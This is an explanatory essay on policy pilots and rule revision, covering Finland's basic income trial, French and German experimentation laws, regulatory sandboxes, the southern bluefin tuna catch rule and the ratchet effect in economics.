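The basic income in Finland's trial equalled the minimum unemployment benefit, so the trial mainly changed how much people gained by taking a job. VATT, the economic research institute that evaluated the trial, gives the example of a job paying €2,000 a month in *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment*. A recipient lost 43 percent of that wage to taxes and lower benefits, instead of the usual 66 percent, and so kept €1,140 instead of €680.

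Even so, recipients worked hardly any more in the first year. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2021) estimates the gain at 1.5 days, compared with an average of 49 days worked in the comparison group. The margin of error ranged from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so a large effect is unlikely. Random assignment mattered because the share of the comparison group in work rose from 8 to 18 percent that year, according to the American Economic Association. A study that followed only the recipients would have wrongly attributed a similar rise to the basic income.

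The gain in the second year was 6.6 days, with a range of 1.3 to 11.9, but another reform makes this result hard to interpret. From January 2018, the "activation model" cut benefits by about 5 percent for unemployed people who did too little work or training in a quarter. According to Social Europe's *Basic income*, it initially covered about two-thirds of the comparison group and slightly less than half of the recipients, some of whom still claimed other benefits. If the reform had the same effect on everyone it covered, it would have had to reduce their work by well over 30 days a year to explain the whole gain, which is implausible for a measure meant to push people into jobs. But it may have affected the two groups differently, and the government did not randomise it. The government could have avoided the problem by delaying the reform for a year or exempting both groups.

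Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and reported less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). This survey finding is weaker, because fewer than a third of recipients and about a fifth of the comparison group responded.

Finland's basic income payments stopped on schedule in December 2018, and no national scheme followed. The government had already declined to fund an extension to people in work. Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018* notes that analysis of the effects began only in January 2019. Employment records arrive a year late, so the second-year results came out in May 2020, 16 months after the last payment. If the results had been excellent, Finland would have had to restart a scheme it had dismantled. Continuing the payments until May 2020 would have cost at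 most about €18 million, and less in practice because many recipients went back to ordinary benefits.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a new rule has a 60 percent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 12. A trial costs 1. The table compares permanent adoption with several kinds of trial:

| | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent adoption without a trial | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
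| Trial that reveals the truth | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5.0 |
| Trial that gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 12 − 1 | 2.84 |
| Small trial that misses some faults | 0.6 × 10 − 0.15 × 12 − 1 | 3.2 |
| Nationwide trial with a reversal cost of 6 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 − 1 | 2.6 |

A trial that reveals whether the rule is good or bad lets the government adopt or drop it accordingly. This avoids an expected loss of 4.8, so the trial would be worth running if it cost less than that.

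Real trials sometimes give the wrong result. If a trial is right 80 percent of the time, the government drops some good rules and adopts some bad ones, but it still does better than without a trial. If accuracy is below about 65 percent, the government should skip the trial, save the money and adopt the rule at once.

Some faults appear only at full scale. A housing subsidy may push up rents if every tenant receives it, but not if a few hundred do. In the table, such faults account for 15 of the 40 percentage points of risk, and the small trial misses them. Finland's experiment had the same weakness, because its two thousand participants, spread across the country, were too few to affect wages, and the government did not raise taxes to pay for the trial. VATT points out that no realistic national policy could have improved work incentives as much as the trial did. A national basic income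 might therefore have raised employment even less.

A nationwide trial of the rule would reveal these faults, but firms would buy equipment and families would move house in response to it. If ending a bad rule wastes 6 of such investment, the nationwide trial is worth 2.6, less than the small trial. The nationwide trial is better if ending the rule wastes less than 4.5 and a bad rule does little harm during the trial. A ministry can reduce this waste by warning people that the rule may end, though they may then respond less than they would to a permanent rule.

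### Legal permission to experiment

France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experiments in law. Article 37-1 allows laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration". Article 72 lets parliament authorise local authorities to depart from national rules on the same terms, unless essential conditions for exercising a civil liberty or constitutional right are at stake.

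A 2021 law sets out how experiments under Article 72 end. A trial may last up to five years, and the government must send parliament an evaluation before it expires. Parliament then decides by law whether to extend or modify the trial for up to three years, apply the measure nationwide, keep it in some places only, or abandon it. If nobody introduces a bill, the experiment ends on its original date. A pending bill extends it by at most a year. The 2021 law added the option of keeping a measure only in some places, which suits a rule that works in cities but not in villages. The different treatment must still respect the principle of equality.

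Germany has had experimentation clauses in individual laws since the 1960s. On 25 June 2026 its parliament, the Bundestag, passed a general clause for cases that no individual clause covers. The *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland durch Erprobungsfreiräume* (2026) lets public bodies ask to depart from federal rules on the procedures, formal requirements and responsibilities of authorities. Each permission lasts up to four years and can be extended once, by up to four more. Within six months of a trial's end, the responsible ministry must examine whether to change the federal rules. The law also requires the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, which had until 25 September 2026 to act.

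The general clause forbids departures from substantive law or tax obligations. A German office could use it to try a faster way of processing benefit claims, but a different benefit formula would still need its own law.

*Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, argues that the clause lets officials set aside procedures that parliament made binding. It also objects that authorities need not evaluate their trials scientifically or document them publicly. The second objection is partly wrong, because an authority must publish a trial's scope before starting it, though the general clause does not require it to publish the results. At a hearing in May, the computer scientist Manfred Hauswirth asked for built-in research and common evaluation criteria, according to the Bundestag's *Moderate Expertenkritik am Bundeserprobungsgesetz-Entwurf*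 (2026). Without them, a ministry may have little more to go on at its six-month review than the opinion of the office that ran the trial.

mobiFlip's *Gesetze als Programmcode* reports that Germany's federal and state governments plan a separate three-year trial, starting in early 2027, to test laws that exist both as text and as executable programs. Officials would still decide cases that call for discretion.

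### Sandboxes for firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms in the mid-2010s. Around 50 countries copied it, but VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* notes that there was little evidence on whether sandboxes helped firms raise money.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that British firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent, and they were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

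A simple comparison with firms outside the sandbox would exaggerate these benefits, because the regulator selects applicants with promising products. The researchers instead compared early entrants with firms that had yet to enter. This removes lasting differences in firm quality, but not differences in timing. A firm applies when it has a product ready to test, which is also when it is likely to look for investors. Some of the 15 percent may therefore reflect the firm's stage of growth.

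Funding and survival also measure whether firms succeed, not whether their customers benefit. A sandbox could attract a lot of investment without showing whether the regulator should relax its rules for everyone.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI systems. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the revised deadline as 2 August 2027, a year later than planned. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amending law also creates an EU-level sandbox with priority access for smaller firms and allows more testing outside sandboxes (ACT, *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters*, 2026).

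Inside a sandbox, authorities cannot fine a firm under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the firm remains liable for any damage it causes. The authorities can also suspend a test. The Act classes AI systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, so a sandbox would be a sensible place to try one. Such a test could show that the software misreads the benefit rule, but not whether the rule should deduct 0.4 for every 1 earned.

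### Unequal treatment

A pilot deliberately treats similar people differently. In Finland, a random draw could give two unemployed people with the same work history very different rewards for taking the same job. France's Constitutional Council accepted such differences in 2004, provided that parliament defines the experiment precisely, designs it with a view to possible general adoption and respects other constitutional requirements.

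The objection is weak when participants can only gain and everyone had the same chance of selection. Finland's basic income trial came close, because the payment matched the minimum benefit and recipients could still claim supplements. The objection is stronger when a trial can leave people worse off, as with a higher tax or a stricter repayment rule. Asking for volunteers would not solve this, because people who expect to lose would stay out and the results would look too good. A government could instead promise participants at least what they would have received under the old rule, but this would remove the losses whose effects the trial was meant to measure.

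### Pilots that come after the decision

Governments sometimes run a pilot to build support for a rule they have already chosen. In the example above, a trial whose result cannot change the decision is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is less than the value of adopting the rule immediately.

In 2008, about a third of France's départements were testing a benefit for low earners under a law that allowed trials of up to three years. Parliament adopted the benefit for the whole country that December, roughly a year after the first tests began and before the evaluators had finished. Australian officials likewise went ahead with Robodebt after its pilot showed that most people did not respond.

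One safeguard is to publish in advance what the researchers will measure and what result would lead the government to drop the rule. Finland did the first of these for its basic income experiment. VATT's *Results of the basic income experiment* reports that the evaluation measured employment from November 2017 to October 2018, as a preliminary plan had specified. The researchers therefore could not pick the months with the best results afterwards, although ten of the twelve months overlapped with the activation model. The plan did not commit the government to any decision.

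### Trials that never end

Supporters of a temporary scheme can keep asking for more time, and Germany's new law makes this easier for trials under experimentation clauses in individual laws. Unless those laws provide otherwise, an authority may extend a trial twice, each time for the full period the clause allows, so a four-year trial could last twelve years. A trial must have proved itself to be extended, but if the authority doesn't reply to a request within one month, the extension is treated as approved, even if nobody has checked whether the trial worked. In France, by contrast, a local experiment continues only if somebody introduces a bill.

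Each extension also gives people more time to invest in the temporary rule. In the example, if the cost of reversal rises above 12, the government is better off keeping the rule even if it knows the rule is bad.

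## The catch rule for southern bluefin tuna

Scientists can use simulated fish to test a catch limit for a migratory stock that several countries share. The countries cannot pilot the limit on part of the stock, because their boats all fish the same population and the effects take decades to appear. Since 2011, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has used a simulation-tested formula to guide the total catch. Its members also agreed in advance how to recognise when the formula no longer fits the facts and what to do then.

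Southern bluefin is a valuable fish sold mainly for sashimi in Japan. Mongabay reports that catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, and that by 2010 the stock had fallen to about 5 percent of its historical size. Eight members share the catch: Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, the European Union and South Africa.

### Why the members accepted a formula

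The members turned to a formula after their way of setting quotas broke down. According to CCSBT's specification of the current rule, they disagreed about the stock's condition and productivity and about which assessment method to trust. They also had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota.

A harvest control rule is a formula for calculating the permitted catch from measurements of the stock. A management procedure is this rule plus the data it uses and the method of analysing them. The members could adopt a procedure without agreeing on how many fish were left, as long as its rule would work acceptably under both optimistic and pessimistic views of the stock. Some experts expected tuna stocks to collapse even if commercial fishing stopped. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2016) presents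 the procedure as a workable alternative to closing the fishery.

From 2002 to 2011, scientists developed and tested candidate rules through management strategy evaluation. They began by building many computer models of the stock, called operating models. The models all fitted the past data but made different assumptions, for example about how many fish die of natural causes.

The scientists then ran every candidate rule on every model. In each simulated period, the computer generated survey and catch data with realistic errors, and the rule calculated a quota from those data alone. Simulated boats caught that amount, the remaining fish bred, and the cycle repeated until the target year. The scientists knew the true number of simulated fish, so they could check whether the rule had rebuilt the stock. The members then compared the candidates against objectives they had agreed on and chose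 one.

Suppose the members want a 70 percent chance of reaching a target, averaged over three models. The invented results below show each rule's chance of success:

| Simulated stock | Fixed quota | Slow-reacting formula | Fast-reacting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Middle | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Optimistic | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 70% |

Both formulas meet the objective, but the fixed quota does not. The faster-reacting formula is safer if the pessimists are right, but it changes the quota more sharply, which makes it harder for fishing companies to plan. The members still have to decide how much stability to give up for safety, but they can do so without agreeing on which estimate of the stock is correct.

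### The Bali Procedure and the survey it needed

The commission adopted its first management procedure, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. It was the first for an internationally managed tuna stock to be evaluated so comprehensively. It was designed mainly to give the stock a 70 percent chance of recovering to 20 percent of its original level by 2035.

One of the rule's inputs was an aerial survey of young tuna, which gave an early indication of how many fish would later join the adult stock and did not depend on fishing boats' records. The survey ended in 2017. Scientists could not simply drop it or substitute other data, because they had tested the rule only with the survey included.

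The last run of the Bali Procedure, in 2016, had provided quotas up to 2020, so the commission had time to develop a successor. *Planning for review of the CCSBT Cape Town Management Procedure* (Davies and Preece, 2023) describes another reason to replace the Bali Procedure. Once the stock had recovered, the procedure would probably have raised catches until the stock fell back to 20 percent. The members wanted a higher target and steadier quotas after reaching it.

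### How the Cape Town Procedure sets a quota

The commission adopted the replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019 and has used it for quotas since 2021. Its designers tuned it to give the stock a 50 percent chance of reaching 30 percent of its original level by 2035. Level here means "total reproductive output", a measure of the spawning stock that gives older fish more weight because they reproduce more successfully.

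Each run of the formula sets a yearly quota for three years. The quota can rise or fall by at most 3,000 tonnes from one three-year block to the next, and the smallest permitted change is 100 tonnes.

The rule uses three kinds of data. The first is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, the number of fish they catch for a given amount of fishing. A higher rate suggests there are more fish.

Gene tagging estimates the number of two-year-olds. In 2017 scientists took tissue samples from 6,480 of them and released them alive. A year later they tested 11,932 three-year-olds from the catch and found 67 whose DNA matched a sample. The 6,480 sampled fish should make up the same share of the whole age group as the 67 matches did of the fish tested, so the age group had 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million, fish.

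To track the adult population, scientists look for parent-offspring pairs and half-siblings among DNA samples. If there are few adults, a sampled juvenile is more likely to have a sampled parent. A simple population model uses these matches to estimate the trend in the spawning stock.

In simplified form, the formula is:

new quota = old quota × (1 + catch-rate effect + adult effect) × young-fish effect

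CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the figures for the latest decision, when the old quota was 20,647 tonnes:

| Measurement | Value | When it leaves the quota unchanged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, four-year average of an index | 1.99 | Between 0.45 and 1.42 | +0.36132 |
| Trend in adults | Just above the growth needed | When it equals that growth | +0.00841 |
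| Two-year-olds, five-year average | 1.83 million | Between 1 and 2.6 million | × 1 |

The catch-rate effect is 0.9 × (1.99 / 1.42 − 1), or about 0.36. Together, the effects multiply the old quota by 1.36973, an increase of 7,633 tonnes. The limit reduces the increase to 3,000 tonnes, so the new quota is 23,647 tonnes.

The formula becomes less sensitive to adults and catch rates as the spawning stock approaches its target. Past that point, the factor of 0.9 drops to 0.005, and the same catch rate would raise the quota by only about 40 tonnes, which is below the minimum change.

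The formula also responds more strongly to a shortage of young fish than to a surplus. It would multiply the quota by 0.35 if the average number of two-year-olds fell to half its lower limit, but by only 1.19 if the number rose to twice its upper limit. However, the 3,000-tonne limit also applies to cuts, so after a collapse in young fish, a 65 percent cut under the formula could be reduced to less than 15 percent. The commission therefore needs a way to depart from the formula in an emergency.

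### The metarules

CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* set out when scientists must check the rule and how the commission may depart from it:

| How often | What the scientific committee examines | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Whether the data, the fishery or knowledge of the stock differ substantially from what the scientists tested, and whether catches exceeded the quota | A finding of exceptional circumstances |
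| Every three years | A full stock assessment, compared with the simulated stocks | A finding of exceptional circumstances |
| Every six years | Whether the rule is on track to rebuild the stock | A new rule, which takes two to three years to develop |

The committee does the assessment and the six-year review in years when it does not calculate a quota. The assessment estimates the size of the stock, but the quota formula does not use that estimate, so a new estimate does not automatically reopen the quota.

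Exceptional circumstances include missing data that make it impossible to run the formula, new knowledge that would appreciably change the operating models, and a measurement outside the range that contained 95 percent of the simulated values when scientists tested the rule. A fiscal escape clause usually responds to an outside crisis, whereas this test checks whether the rule's own assumptions still hold.

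Even if the models are right, each measurement has a 5 percent chance of falling outside its range and causing a false alarm. With three independent measurements a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If every alarm automatically changed the quota, the quota would often change because of noise.

For this reason, a finding of exceptional circumstances only starts a further process. In the same year, the committee must judge how severe the problem is and advise the commission what to do. It may leave the quota alone and recommend collecting more data or reviewing the rule early. If it thinks the quota is dangerously high, it can treat the formula's figure as an upper limit and recommend a cut of at least a stated percentage, based on an urgent new assessment. If the quota seems too low, it can treat the formula's figure as a minimum. The commission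 makes the final decision.

The metarules also explicitly ban "tinkering", meaning small adjustments to the formula's result. Without this ban, a member that wanted 500 more tonnes could present any unusual reading as a reason to renegotiate.

The committee used this discretion in 2012, when the aerial survey found so few young tuna that the result was at the edge of the simulated range. Scientists had already shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with periods of few young fish, so the committee recommended further analysis and no change to the quota.

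### An exceptional catch rate and an unchanged quota

In 2025 two teams compared the latest catch rate, for 2024, with the range simulated in 2019. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, considered the rate to be at or on the edge of an exceptional circumstance. *A check of operating model predictions* (Takahashi and Itoh, 2025), from Japan's fisheries research agency, found that the rate "barely" lay within the range and saw no evidence of exceptional circumstances. The teams disagreed even though the test was numerical, but neither recommended changing the quota.

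The Australian team worried that the catch rate might be misleading. Japanese boats now fish in fewer areas and seasons, so a statistical model has to estimate what they would have caught elsewhere. In recent years it has predicted high catch rates in places where nobody fished. In 2020 scientists had already traced an unusually high reading to the same weakness, the way their models handled missing data, and in 2022 the commission adopted a new index after further simulation tests.

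The index for 2025 was so high that the scientific committee declared exceptional circumstances in August 2026. According to CCSBT, the committee judged the risk to the stock low because the trend in the catch rate was positive, and it still recommended a quota of 23,647 tonnes. The commission then adopted that quota for 2027 to 2029.

The committee's stated reason is partly circular, because the reassuring trend comes from the same index that produced the warning. Two other facts support the decision better. The first is the 3,000-tonne limit, which meant that the average catch rate used in the calculation could have been 18 percent lower without changing the new quota. The increase would have shrunk to about 170 tonnes only if the rate had been 29 percent lower, at 1.42.

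The 2026 stock assessment also estimated fishing pressure at 55 percent of the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch. It put that catch at about 32,500 tonnes a year, well above the new quota. The assessment uses catch rates too, but combines them with other evidence.

### How much of the recovery the rule explains

The stock has clearly grown, but probably by less than CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* suggests. It describes a rise from about 5 percent of the original spawning stock in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2020. The 2020 assessment, cited in CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), used total reproductive output throughout and found a low of 10 percent in 2009. On that measure, the stock doubled by 2020 instead of quadrupling. The estimate was 23 percent in 2023 and 28 percent (range 21 to 37 percent) in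 2026.

The rule deserves some of the credit because it kept the quota tied to evidence about the stock, and members mostly stayed within that quota. Takahashi and Itoh report that total catches were below the quota in every year from 2017 to 2024, by between 386 and 2,513 tonnes. Without an agreed rule, the members might have returned to the deadlock that preceded it.

The stock reached its low point in 2009, three years before the first quota under the Bali Procedure, so something else must have started the recovery. No similar stock without a rule is available for comparison. A fixed low quota might have rebuilt the stock just as fast, although fishing companies would have caught less.

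In 2023, scientists projected a 51 percent chance of the stock reaching the 30 percent target by 2035. In 2026, CCSBT reported that the stock should reach it by 2028. The rule had not changed, so the earlier date reflects more favourable data, better fish survival, or both.

### Rules for albacore and bigeye

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission has adopted a similar procedure for South Pacific albacore, another tuna. Its *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for South Pacific Albacore* (2025) also provides for three-year catch limits, simulation tests and yearly checks for exceptional circumstances.

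The albacore limit can rise by 10 percent between periods but fall by only 5 percent. This protects fishing companies from sudden losses, but it makes the rule slow to respond to a decline in the stock. Three successive 5 percent cuts would reduce the limit by 14 percent. The Cape Town Procedure could have cut the 2024–2026 bluefin quota by about as much in one decision.

The albacore measure also has a sunset clause. It took effect in February 2026 and lapses in February 2033 unless the commission acts. Reviews scheduled for 2029 and 2032 should give members evidence before then.

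According to IOTC (2026), the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's formula for bigeye tuna would have raised the quota from 80,583 to 175,005 tonnes, but a 15 percent limit on changes reduced the result to 92,670. A separate assessment put the spawning stock slightly below the level that supports the largest sustainable catch, so more than doubling the quota would have been hard to defend.

### Errors that the models may share

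Testing a rule on many models protects against relying on a wrong model, but not against an error they all share. The southern bluefin models allow for some known problems, such as unreported catches by non-members. Scientists assumed catches that would amount to about 1,063 tonnes for 2024, whereas later estimates averaged between 223 and 632 tonnes a year for 2007 to 2020.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the models. A Japanese survey of one-year-old tuna has found low numbers for nearly a decade, even though longline catch rates are high. The two-year-olds that scientists sample have become smaller, and Australian boats now catch mostly two-year-olds instead of three-year-olds. Takahashi and Itoh suggest that young tuna may have changed where they live and migrate, which could affect the gene-tagging estimates.

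The quota may also distort the data used to set it. When boats have a larger quota, they may keep small fish that they would previously have released. The recorded catch rate then rises, and the formula may raise the quota again even though the stock has not grown. Preece and colleagues recommend investigating how the youngest fish affect the index.

### Money, aims and shares

The rule depends on data that the members have to pay for. In 2024 they cut the funding for gene tagging, and the scientific committee declared the resulting changes exceptional circumstances. Preece and colleagues warned that keeping the cheaper programme would require a new rule with its own simulation tests. In October 2025 the members restored full funding, but only for 2026.

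A review planned for 2027 will consider whether the rule is on track and how to collect the data more cheaply. It will be the first six-year performance review of either procedure, so only the yearly checks have a track record so far. The commission had scheduled a review of the Bali Procedure for 2017 but worked on its replacement instead.

Scientists could compare candidate rules because the members had agreed on a measurable aim. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecology researcher at the University of Miami, has criticised that aim, telling Mongabay that stabilising a predator at 70 percent below its historic numbers is "a sad conservation goal". A legislature would find it harder to agree on a measurable aim for a tax, since its members may disagree about what is fair. "The AI Economist" also tested its taxes in simulation, but it did not specify what real-world evidence would show that the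 simulation no longer applied.

The members also kept the power to override the formula. Since 2021, they have been allowed to consider conditions in the sashimi market and on Australian tuna farms before they set the quota. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for fish conservation, wants them to adopt the formula's result automatically. Its representative acknowledged in 2025 that the members had so far always followed that result.

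The formula sets only the total catch, so the members still negotiate over shares. Japan and Australia each receive about 36 percent. In October 2025 Indonesia, whose waters include the spawning grounds, had a limit of 1,336 tonnes and asked for at least 3,000 tonnes a year or 15 percent of the future quota. Other members pointed to its record, which includes exceeding its limit by about 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020, according to CCSBT (2025). They left the shares unchanged, and Indonesia said it would reconsider its participation. In 2026 the members agreed on shares for the next three years and amended their resolution on allocation.

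The growing quota makes such disputes easier to settle. If Indonesia had received 15 percent of the 2027–2029 quota, the other members together would still have had about 3 percent more than their combined allocation for 2024–2026. If the formula had produced a cut, any gain for Indonesia would have reduced the others' allocations further. Even eight members might then have struggled to keep following the rule, and a fishery with dozens of members would have more competing claims.

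## What people do when they expect a rule to be revised

The tuna commission recalculates its quota every three years from data that include the boats' own catch rates, so how companies fish today can affect the next quota. Other rules that governments revise regularly create similar incentives. People may hold back effort, hide information or avoid investing because they expect the government to use what they do now against them when it revises the rule.

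### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Suppose 100 families would each gain 2 from living there safely, floods would cost each of them 10, and a dam would cost 500. If the government could bind itself never to build the dam, nobody would move in, because each family would end up 8 worse off. But once the houses are there, the dam prevents damage of 1,000, so the government builds it. The families foresee this and move in. They gain 200 in total, but the dam costs 500, so society is 300 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. A law against building there would have prevented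 this.

Patents are another example. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it does the most good, but inventors who expected this would invest less. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance.

In their general two-period model, Kydland and Prescott write the social objective as S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), where x stands for people's decisions and π for the government's policies. People's first decision, x₁, depends on the policy they expect in the second period, π₂. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so a government that then picks the best π₂ ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. Its choice matches the best original plan only if those expectations do not influence x₁, or if their influence does not change the objective.

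The government in this argument is honest and weighs all the future effects of each decision. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even when all households are identical and so have no conflicting interests.

### A worked example of the ratchet effect

A related problem is the ratchet effect, in which people hold back effort or information because they expect the rule-maker to respond by tightening the rule. Suppose an agency can buy one unit a year from each of 60 suppliers for two years. Each unit is worth 12 to the agency. Half of the suppliers can produce a unit for 4 and the other half for 10, but the agency does not know which are which. It offers each supplier a separate price, and money counts equally in both years.

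An agency that can commit offers everyone 4 in both years. The 30 low-cost suppliers accept, assuming they are willing to break even, and the agency gains 8 a year from each of them, or 480 in total. If it offered 10, all 60 suppliers would accept, but it would gain only 2 a year from each, or 240 in total.

Now suppose the agency can revise each supplier's price after the first year. If all the low-cost suppliers accept 4, anyone who refuses must have a cost of 10, so the agency will offer 10 the next year to those who refused and 4 to those who accepted. A low-cost supplier can therefore refuse, earn nothing in the first year and make a profit of 6 in the second. It will accept in the first year only if it can make that profit then, which requires a price of 10. But high-cost suppliers also accept 10, so the agency cannot tell the two groups apart.

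The agency can pay everyone 10 in the first year, learn nothing, and offer 4 in the second. Or it can offer 4 from the start and accept that some low-cost suppliers will hold out. Suppose 10 low-cost suppliers and all 30 high-cost suppliers refuse. In the second year, the agency would gain 80 from these 40 whether it offered 4 (10 × 8) or 10 (40 × 2), so it may as well stay at 4. Holding out then earns nothing, and the 20 who accepted have no reason to regret it.

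| | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency can revise prices, but suppliers do not expect it to | 30 × 8 = 240 | 30 × 8 + 30 × 2 = 300 | 540 |
| Agency commits to 4 | 30 × 8 = 240 | 30 × 8 = 240 | 480 |
| Agency can revise prices and first offers 4 | 20 × 8 = 160 | 20 × 8 + 80 = 240 | 400 |
| Agency can revise prices and first offers 10 | 60 × 2 = 120 | 30 × 8 = 240 | 360 |

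The freedom to revise prices costs at least 80 with real suppliers who look ahead. If the agency tested its plan on simulated suppliers who never looked ahead, that freedom would seem to be worth 60.

Economists first studied the ratchet effect in factories with production targets. In Martin Weitzman's 1980 model, the planner follows a fixed procedure for revising the target. Suppose workers receive a bonus of 10 for each unit above the target, and each extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.6 units. An extra unit earns them 10 now but costs them 6 next year, so they have less reason to produce it. Publishing the revision formula in advance therefore does not prevent the ratchet effect. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole in 1985, and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole in 1988, studied planners who cannot fully bind themselves.

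A designer who can make binding promises loses nothing by asking people for the truth, because she can promise not to use it against them. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it fails when she cannot make such a promise. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) develops a substitute that treats how much the designer learns as part of the design. People must be willing to take part and report truthfully, and the designer must still want to follow her own rule after learning what it reveals. The agency's best result in the example meets this last condition because a refusal leaves a one-in-four chance that the supplier's cost is low, which is just enough doubt for the agency to keep its price at 4. *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) applies the method to a seller who cannot commit to future offers and formally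 connects the problem to time inconsistency.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from schools

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the theory in a multi-period laboratory game. Workers had private information, and firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back output substantially without competition in the labour market. With competition, the effect almost disappeared, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A firm that punishes a productive worker may lose that worker to a rival. Most taxpayers and benefit claimants deal with a single agency that they cannot easily leave, so their position is closer to the game without competition. A multinational company that can move its profits abroad is an exception.

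Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, found a ratchet effect outside the laboratory. From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid teachers and principals a bonus if their school's test scores exceeded a target based on the same students' earlier scores. A good year therefore raised the school's next target, but only for students who stayed there. Some schools ended at grade 5, when students are about 11, so success in that grade raised the target of the middle school the students moved to, while schools that continued to grade 8 raised their own future targets. If teachers respond to this, schools that end at grade 5 should do better, and their lead should be largest in that grade.

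Macartney compared scores before and after the reform, using data from 1994 to 2005. The table shows the average gains in points, adjusted for the characteristics of students and schools and for teachers' licensing test scores:

| | Schools ending at grade 5 | Schools ending at grade 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Grade 4 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Grade 5 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

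The two kinds of school differed in other ways. Before the reform, 94 percent of those ending at grade 8 were in small towns or rural areas, compared with 46 percent of those ending at grade 5. Macartney therefore subtracted the difference in grade 4 scores from the difference in grade 5 scores, which removes any trend that affected both grades of a school equally. The remaining gap in grade 5 scores was 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation. By comparison, he cites research in which teachers account for 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation. He attributes more than half of the gap to teachers' effort and the rest to principals moving better teachers between grades.

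The estimate would be wrong if something else had affected the two kinds of school differently and that difference varied by grade. Scores rose in every tested grade, so the estimate is not evidence that the bonus scheme failed. A fixed pass mark, the obvious alternative, removes the ratchet but encourages schools to concentrate on students close to passing.

Macartney suggests a milder correction. Some of what students learn carries over, so an extra point this year also helps the school next year. Suppose each extra point raises next year's score by 0.8 but next year's target by 0.9. The school then falls 0.1 further behind that target, which gives it a reason to hold back. If the target rose by only 0.8, that reason would disappear. However, the lower target would be easier to reach, so it might require less effort now.

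### When the power to depart from a rule is worth having

These costs do not mean that a government should never depart from a rule, and several models ask how much freedom to leave it.

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, by Susanne Lohmann, models a strict central banker whom the government can dismiss at a cost. The model starts from one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. A central bank can reduce unemployment for a time by creating more inflation than people expect. Because people know this, they expect higher inflation from the start, and the economy ends up with more inflation and no extra jobs. A strict banker solves this problem but does too little in a severe recession, so the government keeps the power to dismiss the banker.

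Suppose the government would lose 5 by dismissing the central banker. In a normal year it would gain 2 from a looser policy, so it leaves the banker alone. In a severe recession it would gain 20, so the banker loosens policy just enough that dismissal is no longer worthwhile. The arrangement works only if the loss from dismissal is larger than the gain from looser policy in a normal year but smaller than the gain in an emergency. Congress blocked cuts in doctors' fees 17 times, which suggests that legislators had too little to lose from overriding the fee formula for it to hold.

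Lohmann's arrangement does better than a strict central banker whom nobody can overrule, provided that the government can choose both how strict the banker is and how hard it is to overrule them. In practice, the government cannot set either precisely. Britain has a looser version, in which the Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances.

An escape clause that is politically damaging to use can also make a crisis more likely, in which case a rule without one might be better. Suppose a government fixes its exchange rate but can abandon the rate if it accepts the political damage. If unions expect it to do so, they demand higher wages. Keeping the rate then makes the country's exports too expensive and raises unemployment, until the government would rather abandon it.

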